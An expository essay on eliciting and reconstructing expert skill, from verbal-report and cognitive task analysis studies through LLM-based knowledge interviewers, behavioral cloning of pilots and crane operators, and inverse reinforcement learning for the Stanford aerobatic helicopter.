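Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that some kinds of verbal report are much more reliable than others. People who think aloud while working can usually report what they are attending to, but they make mistakes more often when asked afterward to explain why they did something. Knowledge engineers who had the expert work through real cases therefore got more reliable reports than those who asked for general principles.

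Researchers have since measured how much experts leave out. They use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods in which interviewers take an expert through a task step by step, asking what he decided, which signs he used and what else he might have done. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a list of steps compiled from such interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 73 percent of the decision steps and 51 percent of the actions. The decision figure is based on only five steps, but Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) found a similar share missing, nearly 70 percent, when surgeons described how to place a temporary shunt in an artery of the leg.

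In the later interviews, Sullivan's surgeons described 44 percent of all the steps unaided and 66 percent after the interviewer prompted them with questions. This doesn't fit either side of the dispute about rules especially well. Experts can recover much of what they first left out, as Feigenbaum would expect, but a third of the steps were still missing. The real gap may be larger, because the list of steps came from surgeons' descriptions and would omit any step that none of them could put into words.

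Interviewing more people also fills gaps. Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy (1994) recorded six expert programmers at work and then asked them to explain what they had done. One programmer's explanations covered about 41 percent of the steps in diagnosing a problem, and all six together covered 87 percent. Combining interviews is the obvious choice for a company that wants a good manual, but the manual, like a model trained on pooled records, is a poor guide to what any one expert would do.

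### Laser builders and three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had recently announced. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. One electrical lead had to be short for the laser to work, and some builders had kept it short without realizing that its length mattered, so they could not have told anyone else.

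In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because its owner is keeping it secret, doesn't know what the listener needs, or has never noticed it, as with the lead. *Somatic* knowledge belongs to the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist, who could not use the equations of physics to stay upright even if scientists wrote them down. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider must know what drivers in that city expect and what a glance from one of them means.

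A recording can capture much of a specialist's relational tacit knowledge, including some that the specialist would keep secret from an interviewer. A video of the laser bench would show the short lead even though its builder never mentioned it. It would also show hundreds of details that make no difference, and a learner that copied everything would reproduce the lead without any indication that it was important.

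Recordings can also capture somatic knowledge, if the instruments measure the right things. For example, if Cimino judged a valve partly by its sound, rules about air signals would miss that, but a microphone might pick it up. Collins sees no obstacle in principle to machines having such knowledge, since only human bodies are unable to use the equations that describe the skill. In a later experiment, students could balance a simulated pole but could not write a program to do it, which suggests that recordings are most useful for skills of this kind.

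Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to capture. A recording of one cyclist contains the customs of one city at one time, and it will not show how to respond when those customs change. Collins holds that only taking part in social life can teach this. Today's language models have learned many customs from text, which makes the strict form of his claim harder to defend, but they did not learn them from recordings of any one specialist.

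### Language models as interviewers

The old bottleneck in building expert systems was partly a shortage of people who could interview specialists. A language model can interview every employee in a company and write up the answers, so researchers have begun to propose using one as the knowledge engineer.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested the idea in simulation. A language model acting as interviewer had to reconstruct the description of a company data table, starting with only the table's name and columns. It questioned a series of employees, also played by language models, graded its own draft after each exchange, and followed up when someone mentioned a colleague who might know more. In each of 864 runs, one employee began with complete knowledge of the table, and a formula from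 epidemiology determined how pieces of that knowledge spread through an invented company of 20 to 200 people.

In 820 runs, or 94.9 percent, the final description at least mentioned every column, which is an easy standard to meet. Another model, used as a judge, gave the descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The interviewer also overrated its drafts, giving them an average of 7.43 out of 10, and 6.75 once it could see the true description. It often did well without finding the one employee who knew everything. It reached that employee in 48 percent of runs in the smallest companies and 14 percent in the largest.

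The simulation tests whether an interviewer can find knowledge scattered around a company, which is a real problem, but it cannot test whether the interviewer can draw out what an expert is unable to say. Every simulated employee's knowledge was written out in its instructions, so all of it was what Collins calls relational. Zuin and colleagues write that they are trying the system with real staff at Kunumi, a Brazilian company where they work. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

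*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system much closer to what Campbell and GE wanted. It would preserve the knowledge of individual engineers in the energy industry, where many are near retirement. An expert would sit for structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while working through real or simulated problems. A language model would then sort the transcripts, along with the expert's reports and emails, into facts, decision rules, warning signs and good practices. After the expert approved each item, colleagues could question a chatbot that answers from the collection and cites the items it used.

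Cervera describes a design and reports no results. The target is accuracy above 85 percent, as judged by the expert on a sample of answers. But an expert who is mistaken about how he works would approve answers that repeat his mistake, just as the shoppers would have approved an account of their choices that left out the position of the stockings. Comparing the chatbot's advice with what the expert does on new cases would be a better test of fidelity, and checking whether the repairs worked would test performance. Cervera acknowledges that experts who explain themselves poorly will contribute less, and that the design does not capture knowledge that exists only in a team.

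## Flight-simulator pilots and pole balancers

Experts who cannot explain a skill can still perform it while a computer records them. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) credits Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, with naming the method of learning from such recordings "behavioral cloning" in 1993. The first person to try the method was probably Donaldson, who studied a human operator on a balancing task in 1964, according to *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Suc and Bratko, 1999). In 1969, Chambers and Michie were the first to turn such recordings into rules.

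The early researchers chose tasks such as flying a plane, operating a crane and balancing a pole, which people do well without thinking about each movement. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls such skills "sub-cognitive" and argues that people become conscious of them only when something unfamiliar happens. The researchers wanted clones that could do the job and rules that a person could read. A company might then find out what its best crane operator was doing and teach it to the others.

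### Ninety simulated flights

For the best-known of these experiments, described in *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log what a person did at the controls. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, using a mouse as the control stick and keys for the thrust and flaps. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, leveled out, turned right toward a point in the scenery, turned back toward the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed.

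In the experiments that Bain and Sammut (2001) describe in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, the simulator added an entry to the log whenever the pilot changed a control, up to 1,000 times a flight, so the 90 flights produced about 90,000 entries. Each entry contained the new control settings and the state of the aircraft, such as its position, altitude, speed and angles.

A pilot who pulls back the stick is responding to something that happened earlier, at least a second earlier if it was sudden, so pairing each action with the state of the aircraft at the same moment would have been a mistake. Pilots also prepare some responses in advance, so nobody can tell from a log what prompted a particular movement. As an estimate, the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short, fixed time before. When the finished autopilot flew, they delayed its actions by the same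 amount.

They also had to decide what counted as an action. When a pilot pushes the stick left and lets it return to the center, it passes through many small settings the pilot didn't choose. These would have swamped the rest of the data, so they used a filter to keep only the points where the stick was steady or had reached the end of a movement.

Each clone learned from one person's flights, because people can fly the same route in different ways. To hold a steady altitude, one pilot adjusts the throttle, since a faster plane gets more lift. Another leaves the throttle alone and keeps tipping the nose up and down. Pooled records would mix the two techniques, and a clone that learned from them might not hold its altitude.

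The learning program, C4.5, built decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the current readings, each answer leading to another question or to an action. Every pilot's clone had separate trees for the elevators (which raise and lower the nose), the rollers (which bank the wings), the thrust and the flaps. It also had a new set for each of the seven stages of the flight, making 28 trees in all. In words, the elevator tree from one pilot's takeoffs was:

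- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- If it is not, and the plane is not moving, keep the stick level.
- If it is not, and the plane is moving, pull the stick back hard.

A plane flying by this rule usually ends up with its nose about 11 degrees above the horizon, because the built-in delay lets the nose keep rising after it passes 4 degrees. The pilot usually reached a similar angle. But the rule doesn't contain the number 11, and with a longer delay it would produce a steeper climb.

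The trees together produce a coordinated turn, although they interact only through the movement of the plane. In the long left turn, the roller tree banks the plane. Once the bank passes 2 degrees, the elevator tree pulls the stick back, and it pulls harder once the bank passes 10 degrees.

### Who supplied the goals

The trees don't represent a destination. The researchers divided the flight into stages, told the pilots what the stages were, and hand-wrote the code that detected the end of each stage and switched to the trees for the next. The clone turned back toward the runway because this code made that turn the fourth stage.

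Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, used the same arrangement for a simulated F-16 fighter, with 72 learned behaviors. They compared each set of trees to a committee of subpilots, one for each control, and the flight plan to its chairman. The trees came from the recordings, but the researchers supplied the flight plan. Such a clone may copy how a pilot handles the stick in a left turn, but it can't have learned from the recordings why a pilot would turn left.

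The pilots also used information that the log did not contain, at least not in the form they saw it. They steered toward a landmark, and the researchers had advised them to aim for a point near the start of the runway when landing. The trees had only the plane's coordinates and angles as inputs.

### The clean-up effect

Michie and two colleagues reported the clean-up effect in 1990 in clones that balanced a pole. Sammut and colleagues saw it again in their autopilots, which flew very smoothly.

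They suggest that pruning is the cause. Real flights contain lapses of attention and the hurried corrections that follow them. An unpruned decision tree adds branches to account for these, but each rests on only a few examples, and pruning removes such branches. A slip that the pilot did not repeat in the same circumstances therefore disappears from the clone, much as regression removed the psychologists' random errors.

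Two other features of the method probably contributed. The researchers increased the pruning step by step, tested each tree in the simulator, and stopped when the plane could no longer fly properly. These tests added information about outcomes that the recordings alone would not have provided. The researchers also set each control to the average of several recent values so that the stick would not jump. Some of the smoothness must have come from that averaging rather than from what the trees had learned.

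*Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) measured the effect on the simulated F-16. One author flew 90 level left turns, each with randomly chosen targets for altitude, bank angle and final heading. He flew by instruments only, with the landscape switched off, so that he could not rely on anything missing from the recording. Half the flights were used to build the clones and the other half to test them. The table compares average deviations from the targets on the test flights for the pilot, a C4.5 clone, and a clone built with CART, a program whose trees can predict a number instead of a category.

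| Average deviation | Pilot | C4.5 clone | CART clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (feet) | 21 | 34 | 14 |
| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94 | 104 |
| Bank angle (degrees) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The CART clone stayed closer to all three targets than the pilot did, and the C4.5 clone stayed closer to two of them. The clones were much less good at reproducing the pilot's own actions. On recordings it had not seen, the CART clone was wrong about whether the pilot would move a control about 37 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A clone can fly well despite such errors because the exact moment of a small correction seldom matters. The pilot might ease the stick back now or half a second later and end up at the same altitude.

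### A week of failed programs

Bratko's 1997 study compares what people can say about a skill with what a program can learn from watching them perform it, then examines whether the program has learned the same skill.

Eight students practiced on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The cart started two meters from the middle of a short track, and they had to bring it to the middle and keep it there for two seconds without letting the pole fall. They could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The students knew none of this, and the screen showed them four bars labeled A, B, C and D, which represented the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Each student had 150 attempts, with the simulation slowed to an eighth of its normal speed.

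Bratko then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write down their skill as a computer program. They spent about a week producing several programs, typically about 30 lines long, in many versions. All failed. The best brought the cart to the middle of the track but dropped the pole while trying to slow down. A one-line weighted sum of the four readings is enough to decide which way to push. The students explained that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They also said they had paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in one direction, which they could not include because the programs had access only to the current readings.

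One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later recorded two careful runs, starting from opposite ends of the track, and gave the first ten seconds of each to a program that learns decision trees with a formula at the end of each branch. After heavy pruning, the program produced several working controllers from those 20 seconds of balancing, whereas a week of introspection had produced none. The comparison is not quite fair, because by then Zalar knew he was balancing a pole, could watch it on an animated display, and was trying to give a clean demonstration for a learner.

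Bratko found, however, that the clone's runs looked quite different from Zalar's. Zalar usually pushed in one direction for five to eight time steps before reversing. The clone reversed almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as frequently as he did. It behaved more like the one-line formula from control theory than like Zalar. It had matched his performance without picking up his strategy, so anyone who studied its rules to learn how he balanced a pole would have been misled.

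Bratko blamed the way the recordings described each situation. Most cloning studies treated a run as an unordered set of situations and actions, as if only the current readings mattered. But a person's next action also depends on what he has just been doing and on his current aim, which exists only in his head. Zalar also could not have been calculating with exact angles and speeds. He could see that the pole was leaning left or had started to swing back.

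So Bratko rewrote the same two recordings in coarser terms. He reduced each reading to positive, zero or negative, added the previous push to the description of the situation, and dropped moments when nothing in that description had changed, which left 400 of the original 999. A tree learned from these showed a simple strategy. When the pole was rotating in the direction of the push or was momentarily still, Zalar kept pushing the same way in 190 of 191 cases. Once the pole began to swing back, he kept pushing until it was roughly upright, then reversed. The pole rocked from side to side, and he could make the cart drift toward the middle by reversing a little earlier on one side than on the other.

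A controller built on this strategy produced runs that looked much like Zalar's. It was far from optimal, but it still worked when Bratko changed the starting position or the physical properties of the cart and pole. The tree did not specify exactly when to reverse, so Bratko adjusted this until the controller's runs matched Zalar's. He also found by experiment when the cart should accelerate left or right. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from his adjustments, and he judged it by looking at graphs of a single student's runs. His stronger evidence is that a person could follow the rule by eye, unlike a formula that needs the pole's exact rate of rotation.

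### Brittle clones

According to Bain and Sammut, a clone that reproduces a pilot's actions but not his aims may fail completely in a situation outside the range of its training flights, because it cannot work out which action would bring it back on course. This mismatch between the situations recorded in training and those the clone encounters is called covariate shift, and it later became a central problem in cloning drivers.

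Clones often failed even when the task stayed the same. Suc and Bratko report that when many clones were trained from the same kind of recordings, typically well under half became working controllers. A demonstration of one good clone chosen from a batch is therefore weak evidence of the method's reliability.

In their 1994 report, Michie and Camacho wrote that their autopilots kept the F-16 under tighter control than the human pilot had. But Camacho and Brazdil later listed complex controllers and a lack of robustness among the findings of both the 1992 and 1994 experiments.

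That complexity ended the hope of readable rules. In the 1992 experiment, the takeoff rules came to 221 lines of computer code, but those for the approach to landing came to 8,542, too many for a flying instructor to learn much from.

Skilled operators could also be the hardest to clone. Suc and Bratko worked with recordings of six students who had learned to operate a simulated container crane, modeled on those in the Slovenian port of Koper. The main difficulty in operating the crane is that the load swings on its rope. Some students moved the trolley slowly to avoid this, while the fastest accelerated hard, let the load swing and then brought it under control. The slow runs had been by far the most useful for training ordinary clones, because the fast ones depended on exact timing. A company that used the method on its best crane operator might have got a worse clone than it would have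 from an average operator.

### Learning the goal and the action separately

Several groups tried to remedy this by separately learning what the operator was aiming for at each moment and how the controls achieve that aim. If a gust pushes the plane off course, the aim stays the same, and the clone can work out a new action to reach it.

Bain and Sammut's version, GRAIL, learns two sets of rules. The goal rules give the pilot's apparent target in each situation. In their takeoff example, the target is a steep climb until about 1,920 feet, then a shallower one, and an even shallower one just below 2,000 feet. The effect rules predict how the plane responds to the controls, such as how fast the nose rises at a given elevator setting. To fly, the program subtracts the nose's current angle from the target angle to work out how fast the nose should be moving, then picks the elevator setting whose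 recorded effect is closest to that rate.

For takeoff, GRAIL needed 65 lines of rules, compared with 221 for the older clones, and one recorded flight instead of thirty. But it sampled that flight about five times a second, so it still used 1,014 examples, compared with 1,804. For the approach to landing, it needed 680 lines instead of 8,542. Unlike the older clones, however, it could not yet land, and Bain and Sammut had not yet tested their expectation that it would handle new starting conditions better.

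Suc and Bratko got further with the crane. From a run by the fastest student, a program derived an equation for the trolley speed the student seemed to be aiming for:

$$v_{\text{desired}} = 0.902 + 0.090X - 0.0018X^2 + 0.050\,\phi$$

Here $X$ is the trolley's position, which starts at 0 and should end at 60, and $\phi$ is the angle of the rope. The terms in $X$ make the trolley speed up until it is a little under halfway and then slow down until it has almost stopped at the target. The last term damps the swing by making the trolley go faster when the angle increases and slower when it decreases. A separate model, also learned from recordings, predicts how the crane will respond to different forces, and the controller applies the forces predicted to bring the speed and rope length closest to their desired values at the next moment.

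This controller finished faster than the run it came from. To find out how much depended on the exact numbers, Suc and Bratko kept only the directions: speed up before some midpoint, slow down after it, and go faster as the rope angle increases. They then generated random curves that followed these directions and obeyed basic facts of the task, such as stopping at the target. Of 90 such controllers, 75 completed the task within the three minutes allowed. When they used more of their knowledge of the task to narrow down the numbers, all 180 controllers succeeded, in an average of 48 seconds. The fastest took 38 seconds, while the fastest human run took 51.

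As with Dawes's random weights, a wide range of numbers worked once the directions were right. But there is a stronger case here than there was with the psychologists that the controller learned from a particular person. Controlling the swing gave trouble to everyone except the student, who was the most experienced operator, and the rule for doing it came from the student's recordings. The 38-second controller was still not a close copy of anyone, because the student supplied the form of the strategy and the researchers supplied the numbers that made it so fast.

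People can also improve by changing a number while keeping their strategy. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes six volunteers who each practiced on a crane simulator for 200 trials, without knowing that it was a crane, and then met to exchange advice. In 50 further trials, one of them cut his best time from about 76 seconds to 57. He kept the same strategy and attributed the improvement to one numerical detail he had not known before. Another volunteer, who had not developed a consistent strategy, reported becoming confused when she tried to combine the others' instructions with her own method. Different people's methods may not combine well, which is another reason for caution about pooling their records.

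To test robustness, Suc and Bratko ran 30 of their random-curve controllers from six new starting positions, moving the trolley by 10 or 50 percent and sometimes tilting the rope. The controllers succeeded in 162 of 180 tests, about the same rate as from the original position. Earlier clones did worse, and ordinary decision-tree clones usually fail this kind of test.

Camacho and Brazdil's F-16 clones were also robust because they used goals, but the researchers supplied the goals instead of inferring them. The clones' decision trees used the plane's deviations from target values to decide first whether to make a correction and then how large it should be. The C4.5 clone completed all 90 turns without crashing. A third clone, built from short logical rules with linear equations attached, predicted the pilot's actions about as well as the CART clone but could not complete all the turns. Its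 equations sometimes produced extreme control movements when the plane strayed beyond the conditions in the recordings.

A trainer can combine telling and showing. Bain and Sammut describe a system, built by a researcher named Shiraz, in which a trainer watches an autopilot fly and steps in when it goes wrong. The trainer can either correct a rule or take over the controls and demonstrate. Trainers found most of the flight simple enough to put into rules, but some preferred to take over for the difficult parts, especially landing. Their demonstrations began from mistakes the autopilot had made, which recordings of good flights seldom include. All the trainers, including novices, ended up with a working autopilot.

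By 2003, programs could learn both the targets and the control skill for flying a realistic simulated aircraft. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) trained a clone that flew maneuvers in turbulence and reused what it had learned on a route with new maneuvers. They improved the clone by accounting for the pilot's reaction time and anticipation of the next target. A year later, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Suc, Bratko and Sammut used a pilot's recorded behavior only to set limits on a search for a good controller. The resulting clones were simpler and more robust than those that copied actions directly.

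The targets in these systems are settings to reach or hold, such as an altitude or a bank angle. They do not show how much altitude a pilot would give up to keep the right bank angle when he can't keep both. Inferring such trade-offs from recordings requires a reward function, and researchers at Stanford soon tried to learn part of one from an expert helicopter pilot.

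## The Stanford helicopter and its pilot's intentions

A pilot who flips a helicopter in place tries to keep it in the same spot while it turns over. Nobody can do this perfectly, so the helicopter drifts differently each time. Between about 2004 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and their colleagues at Stanford University tried to work out what the pilot was aiming for from recordings of such flights, so that a computer could fly the intended maneuver without copying the drift.

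*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes radio-controlled model helicopters about 1.3 meters long, built for aerobatic competitions. Sensors on board and cameras on the ground tracked the aircraft, and a receiver logged the pilot's commands. A computer on the ground could fly the helicopter by sending its own commands through the pilot's transmitter.

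### Inferring a reward function from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program looks for the policy that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an expert's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Ng and Russell formulated the modern version in 2000.

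Ng and Russell described the expert's task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In the inverse problem, everything is known except the reward function. They also assumed that the expert's behavior was optimal.

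Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that a reward function must then meet. Let $V(s')$ be the total discounted reward the expert can expect from situation $s'$ onward. If the expert takes action $a_1$ in situation $s$, then for every other action $a$

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

This means that no other action would have put the expert in a better position on average. $V$ is a weighted sum of the rewards in different situations, so each comparison between the expert's action and an alternative is a linear inequality, and standard software can find rewards that satisfy all of them.

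Many reward functions can explain an expert's behavior, including one that is zero everywhere. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards that most clearly separate the expert's policy from worse ones. They also add a penalty that favors simple reward functions, in which only a few situations carry any reward, as The Gradient explains. Two of their three algorithms need to know what the expert would do in every situation, but the third can work from a limited set of recorded runs.

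### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set an easier goal, which was to find a policy that does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if the program never identifies those standards exactly. Their example was highway driving. They could both drive, but neither could have written down how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed or a preference for the middle lane.

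They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable aspects of a situation such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

The engineers choose the features $\phi$, each of which has a value between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ are unknown.

The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

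$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a car is in the right lane only at steps 0, 1 and 3 of a drive. Its total for that feature is 1 + 0.9 + 0.729, or about 2.63. Averaging such totals over the expert's recorded drives estimates the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$. The expected reward of any policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward whatever the weights $w$ are.

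The program looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's:

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes that policy's feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at what the expert cares about.
3. If even the widest margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, it stops.
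4. Otherwise, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, computes the new policy's feature expectations, and returns to step 2.

If the first policy keeps hitting other cars and the expert never does, step 2 puts a large negative weight on collisions, and step 4 produces a policy that avoids them. The next guess focuses on any remaining difference, perhaps the choice of lane.

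At the end, an engineer can try out the policies and pick a good one. Alternatively, the program can choose one at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. For this mixture $\tilde\pi$ and the expert's true weights $w^*$,

$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \right| \;\le\; \lVert w^* \rVert \,\lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \epsilon$$

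The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that $\lVert w^* \rVert$ is at most 1. A clone that matches the driver's time in each lane and number of collisions therefore does as well as the driver, whether the driver cared mostly about lanes or collisions. How many recordings are enough for this guarantee depends on the number of features, not on the number of possible situations, which can be enormous.

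The guarantee covers only what the features measure. If the driver also cares about something they omit, the clone can fall short by an amount that depends on how much that omission matters. An engineer who leaves out a feature for pedestrians may get a clone that matches the driver on every listed feature but still drives dangerously.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with rewards hidden in a few regions. It came close to the expert's performance after only a few recorded runs. A simple imitator, which repeated the expert's recorded action where it had one and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. But the comparison favored their method, which started with a model of how moves on the grid worked, including the 30 percent chance that a move would fail. The imitator did not use this model.

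In their driving test, one author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection. The table shows the result for the "nice" style, in which the driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred lanes further to the right.

| Feature | Driver (% of time) | Clone (% of time) | Learned weight |
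|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0 | 0.01 | −0.077 |
| Off the road, left | 0.0 | 0.04 | −0.044 |
| Left lane | 13.3 | 9.0 | 0.008 |
| Middle lane | 20.3 | 22.9 | 0.008 |
| Right lane | 59.8 | 60.4 | 0.032 |
| Off the road, right | 6.6 | 7.6 | −0.004 |

These weights seem to describe the style fairly well, but some others do not. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights penalize the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left and slightly reward collisions, although the driver had no such preferences. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights. A clone can therefore reproduce someone's driving even when its reward function is wrong about what the driver wants.

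### Allowing for an imperfect expert

Matching features becomes awkward when the expert makes mistakes. Often no single policy that is optimal for some sensible reward has the same feature expectations as a fallible person, so the program has to mix several policies, and many different mixtures will match. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, theirs is the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It shows no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

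$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ contains the feature totals along the path, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. If there are only two paths, the formula gives the expert a 73 percent chance of taking the better one when its reward is higher by 1, and a 95 percent chance when it is higher by 3.

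The formula therefore allows for mistakes but gives serious ones a low probability. If a driver takes one wrong turn in a hundred trips, the program can fit that record without assigning the driver a preference for wrong turns. The overall size of the weights reflects how reliable the expert is, since doubling all of them widens the gaps between the paths' scores and makes the better paths even more likely.

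The program finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The direction in which to adjust them is the difference between the expert's average features $\tilde f$ and those the model currently expects:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

If the recorded trips include more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up. The adjustments stop when the predicted and recorded totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

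This deals only with random error. A driver who avoids left turns out of habit leaves the same record as one who avoids them for a good reason, and the program will give left turns a negative weight in both cases.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers used a road map with more than 300,000 segments and described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The model's most likely route between a trip's start and end shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3 percent for an earlier inverse method based on margins and 72.4 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route.

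These figures measure how closely the model matched the drivers' routes, and Ziebart and colleagues did not test whether those routes were good. The model learned from pooled records, so its weights describe the drivers as a group, although the researchers suggest that the same method could learn one person's preferences from that person's driving.

The formula is less well justified when actions have uncertain results, as they do for a helicopter in gusty wind. To handle these cases, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that chance has little effect on people's choices. In 2010 Ziebart and others published a version designed for uncertain results, based on what they called causal entropy.

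### Weights that were unsafe to fly

The Stanford team tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the helicopter itself. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues describe a reward function with 24 features. Most were squared errors, such as the distance from where the helicopter should be, and others penalized large or sudden control movements. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm to find the trade-offs between the features.

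The weights the algorithm produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. It learns by trying policies that are not yet right, which is harmless in a driving simulator but can destroy a helicopter. So the researchers did the comparison themselves, finding the features on which the computer's flying differed most from the pilot's and changing those weights by hand. For example, the first controller for flips oscillated in the air, and the pilot's flips did not, so they raised the penalty for changing the controls.

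This produced four maneuvers that no computer had flown before: a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a steep circle with its nose or tail toward the center. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter was off its intended path by an average of about 1.5 meters over twelve circuits. Abbeel and colleagues write that expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most.

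According to the team's later account, the helicopter performed flips and rolls reliably, but only as well as a novice pilot. The researchers had written out the path it should follow for these maneuvers, and it was hard to write one that a real helicopter could fly. They repeatedly tried and failed to write one for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail down and rocks back and forth like a metronome.

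### One path from several flawed flights

The pilot could fly a tic-toc, so the team extracted the path from recordings of his flights. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) treat each flight as an imperfect attempt at the same intended path. They describe the method as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, except that it extracts a path rather than a reward function. The reward function then follows easily, because it penalizes the controller for straying from the path.

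The Stanford team's pilot was Garett Oku, who could fly impressive aerobatics even with a helicopter he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. For each maneuver, the team typically collected about ten demonstrations and kept the best five or so.

Averaging the recordings moment by moment would not have worked. The pilot flew at a slightly different pace each time, so ten seconds into a maneuver one recording might show the helicopter upside down and another might show it on its side. The average could also be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead wrote down a model of how the recordings came about. In simplified form, it is

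$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}$$

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

The hidden path $z$ contains the helicopter's intended state and controls at each moment. In the top equation, $f$ is a rough model of the helicopter's physics and $\beta_t$ is a correction to it at time $t$, so the path must be one the helicopter could fly. The bottom equation treats $y^k_j$, the $j$-th moment of the $k$-th demonstration, as a noisy view of the hidden path at time $\tau^k_j$, which allows the pilot to be ahead of or behind schedule. The term $\delta^k_j$ represents slow drift away from the intended position. It is separate from the noise, which is independent from moment to moment, because a pilot who is two meters too far left at one moment will probably still be too far left a moment later.

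If the program knew the intended path, it could line up each recording with it. If it knew how the recordings lined up, it could estimate the path. It knows neither, so it alternates between the two:

- With the timing held fixed, it estimates the path and the amount of noise, using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion.
- With the path held fixed, it stretches or compresses each recording to fit, using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition.

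The aligned recordings also improved the model of the helicopter's physics. The rough model did not track the air that the rotor stirs up, and its predictions of vertical acceleration during the first 40 seconds of an airshow were off by about one to two times the acceleration due to gravity. These errors recurred at the same points in the maneuvers, so the program could learn a correction for each point along the path.

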